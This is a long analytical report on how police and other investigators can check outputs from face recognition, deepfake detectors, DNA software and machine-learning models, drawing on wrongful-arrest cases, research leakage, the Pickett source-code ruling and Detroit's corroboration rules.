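The case against Jalil Richardson looked stronger than the one against Dillon because two witnesses identified Richardson. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville reported that a car he had bought from a stranger in a supermarket car park was stolen. Detectives ran the supermarket's footage through face-recognition software, which returned Richardson with a score of 85 per cent. The buyer picked him out of a photo line-up, and so did the buyer's brother, who was at the sale.

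Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. His time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after his lawyer sent them the time cards.

The distance made his whereabouts that day an obvious thing to check, and his employer could have confirmed where he was. Distance alone did not rule him out, because people who sell stolen cars may travel. Richardson says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida.

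The sheriff's office rejects the description of the arrest as a software error. It told Action News Jax that the software only suggested a possible suspect and that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. It also said officers obtained the warrant using the identifications "and other information", which it did not specify. The State Attorney's Office said the 85 per cent match and two identifications were enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

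The line-ups were not independent of the face search, although prosecutors treated them as separate pieces of evidence. In a line-up, police place the suspect's photograph among fillers, which are photographs of people they know to be innocent but who look like the suspect. A face search selects a candidate who looks like the person in the footage, so even an innocent candidate is likely to resemble the culprit more than any filler does. A witness who remembers the culprit well may then choose the candidate because of the same resemblance that produced the search result.

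Some invented figures illustrate how much weaker an identification is when a face search supplied the suspect. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. If police suspected an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his looks, the witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If a face search supplied an innocent lookalike, the witness might pick him 40 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Picks by two such witnesses would multiply the odds by 2.25 instead of 36. Even the 2.25 is right only if the witnesses' mistakes were unrelated, which is unlikely for two brothers misled by the same resemblance.

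The 30 minutes are the best point in the sheriff's favour. People who spend that long with a stranger may notice things the footage doesn't capture, and might recognise that a lookalike is the wrong man, but neither of them did in this case. Officers could make such a line-up fairer by choosing fillers who resemble the person in the footage as closely as the candidate does, though this would probably be difficult without another face search.

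In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Witnesses may choose a lookalike less often than this, because the list leaves out cases where the witness rejected the candidate and the police made no arrest.

### When the match is to the wrong picture

The error in the case of Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, began with the choice of picture to search. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, a West Fargo investigator ran the face on one of the false cards through facial-recognition software, which returned a photograph of Lipps from social media as a possible match. West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo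 police.

Fargo's detectives thought that West Fargo had searched for the woman in the banks' security footage as well as the face on a false ID card. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, said they had "assumed wrongly". He explained that the photograph on a false card does not necessarily show the person using it. Even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card. A fraudster would presumably choose a photograph that looks like her, so a resemblance between Lipps and the woman in the footage would prove little.

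Jay Greenwood, Lipps's defence lawyer, told KFGO that the police had looked at her on Facebook to see whether she resembled the woman in the video, and had done little else. The candidate-list experiments showed that comparing faces again is a weak check on a face search, even when professionals do it. In Lipps's case the comparison should still have raised doubts because, according to her lawsuit, she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not.

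Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She was in custody until 24 December, when prosecutors dismissed the charges because bank records indicated that she had been in Tennessee. For part of her time in a Tennessee jail, she was also being held for unrelated probation violations, so the Fargo warrant may not account for all of that time.

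West Fargo's police had looked at the same match and decided not to seek charges. The lawsuit attributes this to the lack of corroboration, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. If that is correct, one of two neighbouring forces with the same output recognised that it was not enough, and its officers did not need to understand the software to do so.

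Fargo admits errors but denies breaking the law. In its reply to the lawsuit, the city denies that the detective presented Lipps as positively identified or failed to investigate further, and says he also used other methods. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city also acknowledges that it had no written policy on face recognition and no training of its own. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the case permanently.

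The force has stopped using information from West Fargo's system. Under the Fargo Police Department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, officers should now submit all the pictures from an incident for a search. Doing so could have corrected the detectives' assumption about the footage, but searching the footage could also have returned an innocent lookalike.

In another Jacksonville case, police arrested the wrong man even though the software had matched the face correctly. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* describes the arrest of a supermarket manager it calls Nick. In May 2025, a man on a dating app sent sexual messages and two photographs to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The photographs showed Nick, but the sender had taken them from the internet. Six days later, deputies arrested Nick at work.

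A more accurate algorithm would not have helped Nick, because the search correctly identified the man in the photographs. The police needed to know who had sent the photographs, which they could have learned from the account's records. The sender's profile picture did not show the same man. The sheriff's office did not answer the Trib's questions.

### Removing the output

Before making an arrest, an investigator can check for these errors by asking what evidence would still link the person to the offence without the model's output. The investigator must also exclude any evidence that exists only because of that output. In Dillon's case, this includes the line-up, because no officer would have put his photograph in it without the search. No remaining evidence connects him with the restaurant, and the manager's account of a regular customer points to somebody else.

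Without the search and both line-ups, the only evidence against Richardson is the sheriff's unspecified "other information". The case against Lipps, without the Facebook comparison, rests on whatever other methods Fargo's detective used. The Trib found nothing that connected Nick to the dating account. If the seller of the stolen car had left a fingerprint on the paperwork and it was Richardson's, it would still have linked him to the sale, because a fingerprint doesn't depend on how anyone's face looks.

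The question doesn't measure how strong the remaining evidence is. Most people in a database of Florida driving licences live in Florida, so a Florida address would remain as evidence without the output but would rule out almost none of the candidates. The useful links are ones that few innocent candidates would share, such as owning the phone that the car seller used.

Asking the question also doesn't turn up evidence of innocence, and an investigator might find one modest link and stop looking. It therefore helps to also ask what evidence should exist if this person did it. If Dillon was a regular at the restaurant, he should have appeared in weeks of older footage and his phone should often have been in Jacksonville Beach.

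The test requires investigators to have other evidence before they detain someone. Once they have it, they can weigh the match as well. The test would arguably be too strict if they had to ignore the match entirely, because a good match from a clear photograph is real evidence, and leaving it out would understate the case against a guilty suspect.

The test only works if people know which statements came from the software, and in a Maryland case they may not have known. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) summarises the ACLU's account. Banks emailed a fraud suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. A detective then applied for a warrant, stating that Williams had been identified and that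 the detective had confirmed this by comparing photographs. A judge who read only that could have thought a person had recognised her.

### An invented football match

Generated text can be separated even more easily from the label identifying it as machine output, because it reads like the rest of a report. West Midlands Police's material on whether to exclude visiting fans from a game in Birmingham included a football match that never took place, which Microsoft's Copilot assistant had generated for the force.

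The police needed only to look up a fixture to check the output this time, not interpret a score. But readers have no particular reason to check a fluent sentence about a past match, whereas "93 per cent" at least makes them wonder what the number means.

Removing the output is still useful here, because without the invented match the police would have had to justify excluding the fans with whatever other evidence they had. Finding one false sentence does not show whether that evidence was good or bad. Removing the output also does not show whether the sentence was true, and somebody had to look up the match to find that out.

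People who receive such advice are in a worse position than its writer. Unless the document identifies the passages that a language model supplied, readers cannot remove those passages and would have to check every statement equally. An officer who uses a model to draft a briefing can prevent this by noting an independent source beside each factual claim and deleting any claim without one.

### Fifteen known arrests, out of an unknown number

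The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States due to police reliance on false face matches in its July 2026 filing for Dillon, up from the 14 it had counted in April. By late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project was citing at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

These counts lag behind events. For 13 of the other arrests, Dillon's lawyers give the dates of the arrest and the first press report. The delay ranged from about two months to almost five years, and in five cases it was a year or more. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public only in April 2026. More wrongful arrests from 2024 and 2025 will therefore probably become public, so a low count for a recent year does not show that police have improved.

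Some errors may never be counted. People who plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, or who never learn that police used a face search, are unlikely to sue. Nate Freed-Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, says that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. In Reno, the detective concluded that Killinger's arrest was wrongful, but a superior ordered the detective not to write a report on it, according to court records.

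Which cases count also depends on the definition of a wrong output. Jacksonville's prosecutors told Action News Jax that they knew of two cases in which the sheriff's face-recognition software had helped identify the wrong suspect, Richardson's and Dillon's. Although Nick spent a night in jail, his case would not belong on a list of false matches because the match was correct.

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests could not show how often police wrongly arrest people after a face search, because nobody has published the total number of arrests that follow one. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5 per cent of 1,000 such arrests, but only 0.015 per cent of 100,000.

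The list also doesn't show how often investigators catch a wrong match, because it contains only the matches they failed to catch. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps is one of the few successes on record, and it became public only because Fargo arrested her anyway. When a detective rules out a candidate after one phone call because the person was at work, usually nobody records the match as a software error. A police force could learn far more about its own reliability by recording the outcome of every search, including the names its officers ruled out.

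## What repeating and checking a model's results has revealed

Investigators usually receive a model's output without any record of whether earlier outputs proved correct, so they depend on checks made by other people. Suppliers may call any of these checks "validation", but there are four main kinds, and they expose different faults.

One way to check a model's output is to run the model again on the same input. A fraud model built from decision trees will give a claim the same score every time, so the examiner learns nothing from repeating the run. Chatbots often word an answer differently on a second attempt and sometimes give a different answer. Some DNA programs use random sampling, so their results also vary a little. If the results vary widely, a single output deserves little weight, but consistent results can still be wrong.

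Rerunning the developers' code on their own data shows whether it produces the published result. A tougher check, usually called external validation, is to test the model on new data from another time, place or organisation. An organisation can also test the model on known cases from its own setting, which is called local validation.

| Fault | Same input again | Developers' data and code | New data | Local cases |
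|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable output | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Overfitting | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Leakage | No | Yes, if someone inspects the code | Usually | Usually |
| Dataset shift | No | No | Only if the new data resemble the user's cases | Yes |
| Class imbalance hidden by an accuracy figure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious correlation | No | Sometimes | If the new data lack the pattern | If the local cases lack the pattern |

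Testing a model on new or local data usually reveals a fault only as a drop in accuracy. Finding the cause generally requires the original data and code.

### Leakage in published research

Leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training, is common in published research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers in which researchers had found leakage in other people's work. In total, these researchers found 294 affected papers across 17 fields.

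Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the data and code are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly. Under a narrower definition, a result is reproducible if running the same code again gives the same number, which can happen even if the code has a serious bug.

"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" describes eight types of leakage. The most basic is having no separate test data. Others are subtler, such as using the test data to decide which inputs the model should have, or letting the same patient appear in both training and test data. An input can also reveal the answer, as when one model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it.

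They also count testing a model on the wrong kind of case as leakage. A study of autism, for example, left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A fraud model would look better than it is if its developers tested it only on proven frauds and obviously honest claims. Earlier writers did not call this leakage, and the broader definition increases the count.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by two researchers and last updated in May 2024, includes 648 affected papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. Twenty of the reviews on the list state how many papers they examined. Together, they found 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55 per cent.

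That percentage is not an estimate for machine-learning research as a whole, because reviewers tend to look where they suspect problems, and the law review alone supplies more than a quarter of the 560. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some errors. The count also depends on judgement. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the survey, counted all 62 papers from a review of COVID-19 chest scans, while the running list counts only 16.

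### How a model of civil war was given the answers

Kapoor and Narayanan then re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 15 recent papers that tested their predictions on separate data, and 12 of these shared their complete data and code. Four of the 12 had leaks. These four were the only ones of the 12 to claim that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted factors. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models' advantage disappeared or almost disappeared in all four.

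The most instructive case of data leakage is in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and others. They used a random forest to predict outbreaks of war from 90 facts about each country, such as agricultural exports as a share of its economy. They reported a score of 0.94 for how well the model ranked outbreaks above peaceful cases. Guessing would score 0.5.

More than 95 per cent of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 facts were missing for every case. The paper did not mention this. Researchers often fill such gaps with estimates, a step called imputation, but here the imputation program also had access to the outcomes. The leak had three steps:

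1. In the training data, the program found which values tended to go with war and which with peace.
2. In the test data, it used each case's recorded outcome to fill the gaps with values typical of that outcome.
3. The random forest received these values and "predicted" the outcome from them.

An insurer would make the same mistake if it had a clerk who knew which claims were fraudulent complete half-empty claim forms, then tested a fraud model on them. In the civil-war data, the original export figures for war and peace overlapped a good deal, but the filled-in figures were completely separate.

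Kapoor and Narayanan ran the published code again and then corrected the leak. The three older models in the table use logistic regression.

| Model | Published score | Same code run again | Leak corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and others | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

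Running the code again reproduced the main result almost exactly, even though a data leak had made that result wrong. Two earlier critiques of the paper had also missed the leak, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and others released in reply. The corrected scores are not reliable measures of the models either, because most of the values in the test data are missing, and filling them in a different way does not fix that.

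Two other teams introduced the same leak into their work by reusing training data in which missing values had already been filled in. One team reported a score of 0.91, which fell to 0.75 after correction. The Fearon and Laitin model scored 0.79 on the same corrected data.

The fourth paper had a different leak. Its inputs included a record of whether a war had ended, which was blank unless a war had begun. One of its models was right 99.0 per cent of the time before correction and 97.4 per cent afterwards. A simple rule, that a country is at war this year if it was at war last year, was right 97.5 per cent of the time.

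An investigator can ask for a comparison with a simple rule without knowing how the model works. A fraud examiner, for example, could ask whether the model finds more fraud than reviewing the same number of claims, starting with the largest.

Investigators can also easily ask how many true cases a test included. Another of the 12 papers had no leak, but it tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. It reported a score of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

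Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found the four leaks by reading the papers. Their survey covers scientific claims. Companies can often discover an inflated figure by trying a product on a small scale, but Kapoor and Narayanan add that leakage has also exaggerated performance in practical settings, including the prediction of child maltreatment.

### The gap on new cases

A model can be less accurate on new cases even if nobody finds a mistake in the original test. In *The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 preprint, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues used 410 images from a Canadian hospital group to test four models that classify chest X-rays. One came from an outside developer, who reported that it flagged 96 per cent of abnormal images and passed 93 per cent of normal ones.

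On the hospital's images, sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points below the developer's figure, with a margin of error from about 14 to 29 points. The false positive rate was 10.5 points higher. With a sensitivity gap of that size, a model advertised as missing 4 in 100 abnormal X-rays would miss about 25.

The 410 images included 250 chosen at random and 160 selected because they might be difficult, such as poor-quality images and unusual or urgent findings. For urgent findings the gap widened to about 43 points, though with only 40 such images the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 27 to 60. An average over ordinary cases would not have revealed this weakness.

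Some of the gap may reflect different ideas of what counts as abnormal. The outside developer's model looked for ten kinds of abnormality, and the hospital's radiologists may have counted others. A hospital that wants every abnormality flagged would still have a problem, and retraining the model on more images of the same ten kinds would not solve it.

Sanayei and colleagues also calculated how many cases a local test needs. If a supplier claims a sensitivity of 95 per cent, about 203 abnormal images give a good chance of confirming that the true figure is at least 90 per cent. Confirming that it is at least 70 per cent takes 19 images. The whole exercise needed about 400 images, or 1 per cent of what the hospital group produces in a year.

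A police force that tests its face search on cases with known answers could include hard ones of this kind, such as blurred stills and siblings who look alike. Detectives would be good at choosing these, because that takes experience of police work, not of machine learning. Being sure of the answers is harder. The hospital had radiologists' reports to compare with the model's results, but a detective often has no equivalent for an old case.

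### Deepfake detectors on real deepfakes

More recent tests show a similar gap in forensic work. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI to look or sound real. An investigator who receives a suspicious voice message may run it through a detector, which estimates whether the message is fake.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors scored, on average, 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than they had on the academic datasets used in earlier tests. On the same scale as the civil-war scores, no unmodified open-source detector scored above 0.58, and many did about as well as guessing.

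The researchers suggest that the detectors had learned correlations found in the academic datasets but not in real deepfakes, which would be both spurious correlation and dataset shift. A person using the detector would see only a high-confidence result, with no sign of either problem.

In the original tests, the best commercial deepfake detector was right 82 per cent of the time, and three open-source models that the researchers had trained further were right 61 to 69 per cent of the time. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose better training settings for one of the open-source approaches and reached 81 per cent. A poor result on new data can therefore come from the training settings as well as from the method itself.

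If one clip in ten were fake and a detector were 82 per cent accurate on both real and fake clips, only about a third of the clips it flagged as fake would be fake.

Both deepfakes and detectors have changed since 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes, and blinded tests of public detection websites, also found a gap. The paper introduces its own detector, so its researchers had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of other detectors.

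### Two DNA programs and one sample

A DNA laboratory measures fragments of DNA, which appear as peaks on a chart. If a sample holds only a little DNA from several people, their peaks overlap, some real peaks are missing and some false ones appear. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele use the peaks to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the peaks are if a particular person contributed DNA with how probable they are if an unrelated person did instead.

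Because these programs rely mainly on statistical models that scientists have specified, leakage and overfitting are smaller worries. But their results still depend on built-in assumptions, and a program that does well on easy samples may not do well on hard ones.

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same item. Both results supported the conclusion that the defendant had not contributed DNA to it, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24 for that conclusion, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

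The two results differ by a factor of at least 50,000, which can matter even though they support the same conclusion. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 that the man had touched the item. The STRmix result would lower those odds to about 4 to 1, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would make the odds 12,000 to 1 that he had not touched it.

The developers of both programs replied that the inputs differed. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, explains in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* that STRmix ignores peaks below a set height, while TrueAllele considers all of them. It adds that STRmix produced more results pointing to exclusion when it had more of the peaks. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), who include the STRmix developer John Buckleton, also say in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"* that the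 outputs become more similar if the inputs do.

This explanation is credible, since two competitors agree on it. But the problem remains, because someone chooses the cut-off for small peaks and the investigator normally sees the result of only one choice. Thompson concludes that such analyses rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and calls for tests on samples of known origin that closely resemble the evidence.

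A single case does not show how often such large differences occur. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a review of the field, reports that results for mixtures from STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally differed by less than a factor of ten. For a sample with little DNA, an investigator could still ask what ratio the laboratory would get with a different cut-off or program.

### The source code in State v. Pickett

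A New Jersey court had to decide whether a defendant could examine the inner workings of such a program. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased the men and arrested Corey Pickett and another man within a few blocks. Police also found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route.

Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for it. TrueAllele linked him to the revolver as well. His lawyers asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, so that an expert could check it before the judge decided whether the result was reliable enough to use.

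Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret and wasn't needed to judge the program. He pointed to more than thirty validation studies and publications. He also estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

The company offered to let the defence's expert inspect the code if he worked under video surveillance, took notes only by hand and accepted an automatic fine of a million dollars for any breach. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, said he also needed to run the code and did not believe any expert would accept such liability.

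The trial judge refused to order wider access, but the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed this decision in February 2021. The court held in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) that defendants who show a particular need for the code of a novel DNA program can have it under an order protecting its secrecy. Courts should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else special to the case.

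The judges relied partly on what earlier reviews had found. Adams had examined the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program New York City used in thousands of prosecutions. According to the technology-policy group Upturn, he found coding errors and discovered that the code did not carry out the methods used in the program's validation studies. The studies were therefore poor evidence about the program the laboratory was using. The judges also mentioned coding errors in STRmix.

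STRmix (2021) responded that outside groups had given the court some incorrect information about its program. In a later case, New Jersey prosecutors argued that extensive testing on samples with known answers counted for more than reading code. They complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried STRmix.

### Code or independent tests

Upturn (2020) argued in the Pickett case that programmers can make fatal mistakes even when the scientific method is sound. It also pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. An investigator can check for the same mismatch without reading any code by asking which version the testers used.

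Tests with known answers can expose a problem whatever its cause, but only if it occurs in the test cases. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022) reports tests of the program on more than 280 mixtures of DNA from two to five people. If a bug affected one mixture in 1,000, a test of 280 mixtures would have only about a 24 per cent chance of including an affected one. A study of STRmix by 31 laboratories used 2,825 mixtures, enough to raise that chance to about 94 per cent.

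Even then, the testers might not notice the bug, because they know who contributed to each mixture but not exactly what the ratio should be. If a bug turned a correct ratio of 1,000 into 100,000 for a true contributor, the result would look like a success.

Testers can catch some errors of this kind by comparing mixtures with people who did not contribute to them. If the program's ratios are right, these people should get a ratio of a million or more at most once in a million comparisons. But confirming that takes millions of comparisons, and the comparisons are less informative if they all use the same few mixtures.

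Reading the code can reveal a rare bug that tests would miss. But it doesn't show how often the program gives a misleading answer in practice, and correct code can still implement a poor method. STRmix and TrueAllele could have produced different results in Thompson's case without a bug in either program.

A trained model's source code reveals even less by itself, because much of what determines the output is in numbers the model learned from its data. Kapoor and Narayanan needed both code and data to find the civil-war leaks. A supplier that discloses its code but not its training data leaves out much of what an expert would need.

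Independent tests are therefore more useful than code to a lay investigator, who can ask who ran them and how closely the test cases resemble the evidence. Code is useful mainly to an expert acting for the investigator or the defendant, but letting experts inspect it also helps lay investigators indirectly, because a leak or bug that one expert finds may affect many other cases.

### Can a checklist help a non-expert?

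Checklists are meant to help readers without expertise examine a study more as an expert would. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, lists 32 things that a scientific study using machine learning should report, including three on leakage and three on measures of performance and uncertainty.

The checklist is meant for researchers and the people who review their papers, but an investigator could turn many of its items into questions for a supplier. Some of the answers need a specialist.

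| What the checklist asks for | A question for a supplier | Who can judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missing data | How much of the test data was blank? | Investigator |
| No duplicates or related cases across training and test data | Did the same people appear in both? | Investigator, if the answer is true |
| Legitimate inputs | Would we know each of these facts when we run the model? | Investigator, often better than the developer |
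| Preparation and modelling that use only the training data | Did the test data influence any step before the test? | Specialist |
| A suitable measure of performance | What share of flags would be right at our base rate? | Investigator |
| A measure of uncertainty | How many true cases did the test include? | Investigator |
| Evidence from outside the study | Who else has tested it, and on what cases? | Investigator |

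A reader of the civil-war study who asked about missing data and learned that over 95 per cent of the test data was blank would have had good reason not to rely on the results, even without knowing what imputation was.

This works only if the answers are true and complete. Kapoor and Narayanan have a separate sheet of 21 questions about leakage, and they warn that nobody can verify the answers without the data and code. False answers may also reassure a reader who would otherwise be suspicious. They also say that filling in and judging the sheet takes some expertise in machine learning. *REFORMS* (2023) acknowledges that no single document can teach all the subtleties.

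Medicine has similar guides. Sanayei and colleagues note that one of them, TRIPOD, recommends testing predictive models on outside data. In 2019, Yun Liu and others published the guide *How to Read Articles That Use Machine Learning* for doctors in the medical journal *JAMA*. It builds on questions that doctors already ask about research, such as whether the patients studied resemble their own.

Doctors are an encouraging comparison because most have no training in machine learning either. But many have learned to read studies of diagnostic tests and are used to terms such as sensitivity, so a detective who has never read such a study would need more help with the same guide.

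There is little evidence that any of these checklists improves judgement. Princeton University's *REFORMS* mentions that researchers used a medical-imaging checklist to exclude papers from a review. That shows which papers reported the required details, but not whether the checklist helped readers judge the models. Kapoor and Narayanan tried their 21 questions on the four flawed civil-war papers and report that the questions would have revealed every leak. But they had written the questions and already knew the answers, so other people might do much worse.

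A fair experiment would give investigators reports on several models, some sound and some with data leakage, and let half of the investigators use a checklist. Including sound models would show whether the checklist merely made people distrust everything.

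## Rules that require training, disclosure or corroboration

Investigators don't have to use a checklist or question a supplier unless someone with authority over them requires it. A court, a legislature or a police chief can require them to take a course before using a system, to disclose that they used it, or to find other evidence before acting on its output. Officers can comply with such a rule without judging outputs any better, so the useful evidence is about what they did differently after it took effect. Detroit has the most evidence of this kind because its police regularly publish counts of their facial recognition searches.

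### What Detroit requires before an arrest

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over a shop theft, after a facial recognition search wrongly suggested him as a suspect. According to the news site BridgeDetroit, a shop employee who had seen the theft only on security footage picked him out of six photographs. Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the terms, which the court can enforce for four years.

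Officers may not arrest anyone or request an arrest warrant based only on a face match, or on a match plus a line-up. They need "additional independent reliable evidence". Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect. Only witnesses who saw the culprit in person may view the line-up, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's.

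The rule about line-ups closes a gap in other rules. Detroit's 2019 policy already said that a match was only a lead and could not be the sole basis for an arrest. Yet in February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false match. Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" to support a match, and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state to make clear that a line-up held after a face search does not count as such evidence.

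Some of Detroit's other line-up rules give less protection than they appear to. Officers may not use the photograph that the search returned, but if it shows an innocent lookalike, another photograph of that person will also resemble the culprit. Officers must also avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, so the lookalike may still stand out. Most of the protection comes from the evidence that the supervisor has to check first.

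Under the settlement, detectives and prosecutors also see a report with each lead. It includes the original photograph, any enhanced version, and a list of features that could make the result less reliable, such as poor light. It also gives the number of other pictures of the same person in the database. If there are five and the search ranked none of them highly, the detective has a reason for doubt. The report has no space for a similarity score, so a detective can't mistake "93 per cent" for a probability. It carries a printed warning that any result is wrong if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

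Detectives must attach this report to any request for a warrant against the person it names. In Kimberlee Williams's case in Maryland, such a report would have shown the judge that her name came from software.

Detroit also limits face searches to serious violent crimes and home invasions. This limit alone would have ruled out the searches that led to the arrests of Jalil Richardson, for a stolen car, and Angela Lipps, for bank fraud. But it would also rule out searches that correctly identify a fraudster. The limit prevents errors by reducing the number of searches and doesn't help investigators judge the results.

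### Searches fell before the settlement

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The police attribute the fall to the settlement and the policy changes that followed it.

The Detroit Police Department's own weekly counts suggest that most of the fall in its facial recognition searches had already happened by early 2024. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) lists 69 searches by 25 June 2023. The department had counted 92 by 15 October, and only eight more in the rest of the year. The 2024 report lists six searches in the first eight weeks of that year, and the 2026 report lists one by 12 April.

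| Period | Searches | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 25 June 2023 | 69 | 2.7 |
| 26 June to 15 October 2023 | 23 | 1.4 |
| 16 October to 31 December 2023 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 1 January to 25 February 2024 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 26 February to 31 December 2024 | 22 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 1 January to 12 April 2026 | 1 | 0.1 |

About three-quarters of the fall in the weekly rate between early 2023 and 2025 had happened by February 2024, four months before the settlement.

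The department had already tightened its rules by then. In August 2023, after Woodruff's arrest became public, the police chief announced that a supervisor would have to confirm an independent reason for suspecting anyone shown in a photo line-up (Cwiek, 2023, for Michigan Public). The Detroit Police Department's directive *Facial Recognition* (2023), approved the same month, required officers to get written approval from two commanders before making an arrest or requesting a warrant after a match. By March 2024, investigators also had to document their corroborating evidence, according to the department's *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024), a briefing for the city's Board of Police Commissioners.

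Rules may therefore have caused much of the fall, but mainly those the department adopted before it settled. The settlement extended them and made them hard to weaken for four years. The publicity about Woodruff coincided with the new rules and could have made detectives more cautious by itself.

The end of the city's software contract is a less likely cause, because Detroit's officers still made 100 searches in 2023. The city has spent nothing on face recognition since 2022 and relies on the state police's system. The weekly figures might also miss searches that officers request from the state police. The department told BridgeDetroit that its reports include those searches, but the state police quoted $1,000 for the records that could confirm this.

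### Better judgement, avoidance or lost leads

The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from about 60 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2023 up to mid-October. In 2025, only one of the nine searches produced one, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). If detectives were making fewer searches because they had become better at recognising when one would help, the share that produced a lead should have risen.

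This does not rule out better judgement, because the examiners who check the candidates may have become stricter. The sample of nine searches is also very small. If the true share were still 40 per cent, a sample of that size would produce one lead or none about 7 per cent of the time.

Detectives avoiding face searches would explain the figures at least as well. A face search is most useful to a detective who has no suspect, but under the new rules that detective must still find independent evidence before holding a line-up. Phone records might provide it, but police may need a warrant to get them, and a judge may refuse one if the match is all they have. Some detectives may reasonably conclude that the search isn't worth the trouble. Victoria Camille, a member of the police board, welcomes this and told BridgeDetroit that face recognition should be a "last resort".

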